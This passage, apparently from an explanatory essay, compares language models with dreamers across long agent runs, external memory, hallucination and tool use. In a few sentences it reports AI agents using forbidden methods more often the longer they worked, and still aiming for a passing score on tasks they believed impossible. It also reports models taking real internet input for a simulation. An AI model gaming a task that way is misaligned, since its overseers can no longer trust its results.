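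Lucid dreamers' tasks in the laboratory usually lasted seconds, while each run in the four Anthropic incidents involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, far longer than anything researchers have measured in dreams. But sustained thought also includes noticing errors, and persistence can make errors worse. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task and turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked. In that test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible. They had noticed the problem but still aimed for a passing score.

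Models can work for so long partly because much of their memory is outside the trained network, which normally does not change during use. Each time a model adds a piece of text, it can draw on the instructions and the text so far, up to a limit. During a long job, other software may replace older text with a summary, and the model can save notes or files and reread them later. The goal is therefore still written down hours later. The woman in the dream kitchen had no written reminder of the passport when she started packing shoes for a school trip.

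A written record can also preserve mistakes. If a model notes that a system is simulated, it may later treat the note as fact and build on it. A summary may leave out the doubt in the original conclusion. External memory helps a model keep to its goal, but someone or something still has to check whether the notes are true.

### Whether language models are like dreamers

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy called language models "dream machines". The comparison is appealing because a model that writes without looking anything up draws on what it learned in training, and each piece of text it produces becomes part of the input for the next. World-model agents practise in a similar way. This process doesn't require the text to be true, so a model can describe a nonexistent book as fluently as a real one. Developers call such errors hallucinations.

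A language model that invents facts differs from a dreamer in several ways. Even without tools, it receives outside input from the user and can correct an answer when the user objects. When it invents a book, it gets a fact wrong rather than mistaking the source of an entire scene, as a dreamer does. There is also no good evidence that a model has any sense of being somewhere. Invented facts are closer to confabulation, since Schnider's patient was awake and could see the hospital while giving a false account of why she was there.

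Tools weaken the comparison with dreaming further. A model that can search the web, run a program or receive pictures from a camera gets results that it did not generate and that may contradict its output. If its output says that a program works, running the program can show that it fails. This resembles a waking person tracing a ringing sound to its source.

But live input only helps if it changes the model's conclusions. The models in Anthropic's incidents received hours of information from the real internet but interpreted much of it as part of a simulation. Similarly, the dreamer in the kitchen took her alarm clock for a phone. Her error was the opposite of theirs, since she believed an invented scene was real. Sleep had also cut her off from nearly everything that could have corrected her, while the models had plenty of evidence.

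Ordinary dreamers have experiences but would struggle with most of these tests, so failing them is not evidence that a language model lacks experiences, and passing them is not strong evidence that it has them. Lindsey's results show the limits of what behaviour can establish. He could confirm that a model had named the concept he planted because he had chosen it, but he had nothing against which to check the model's added claim that the thought felt as though it came from outside.
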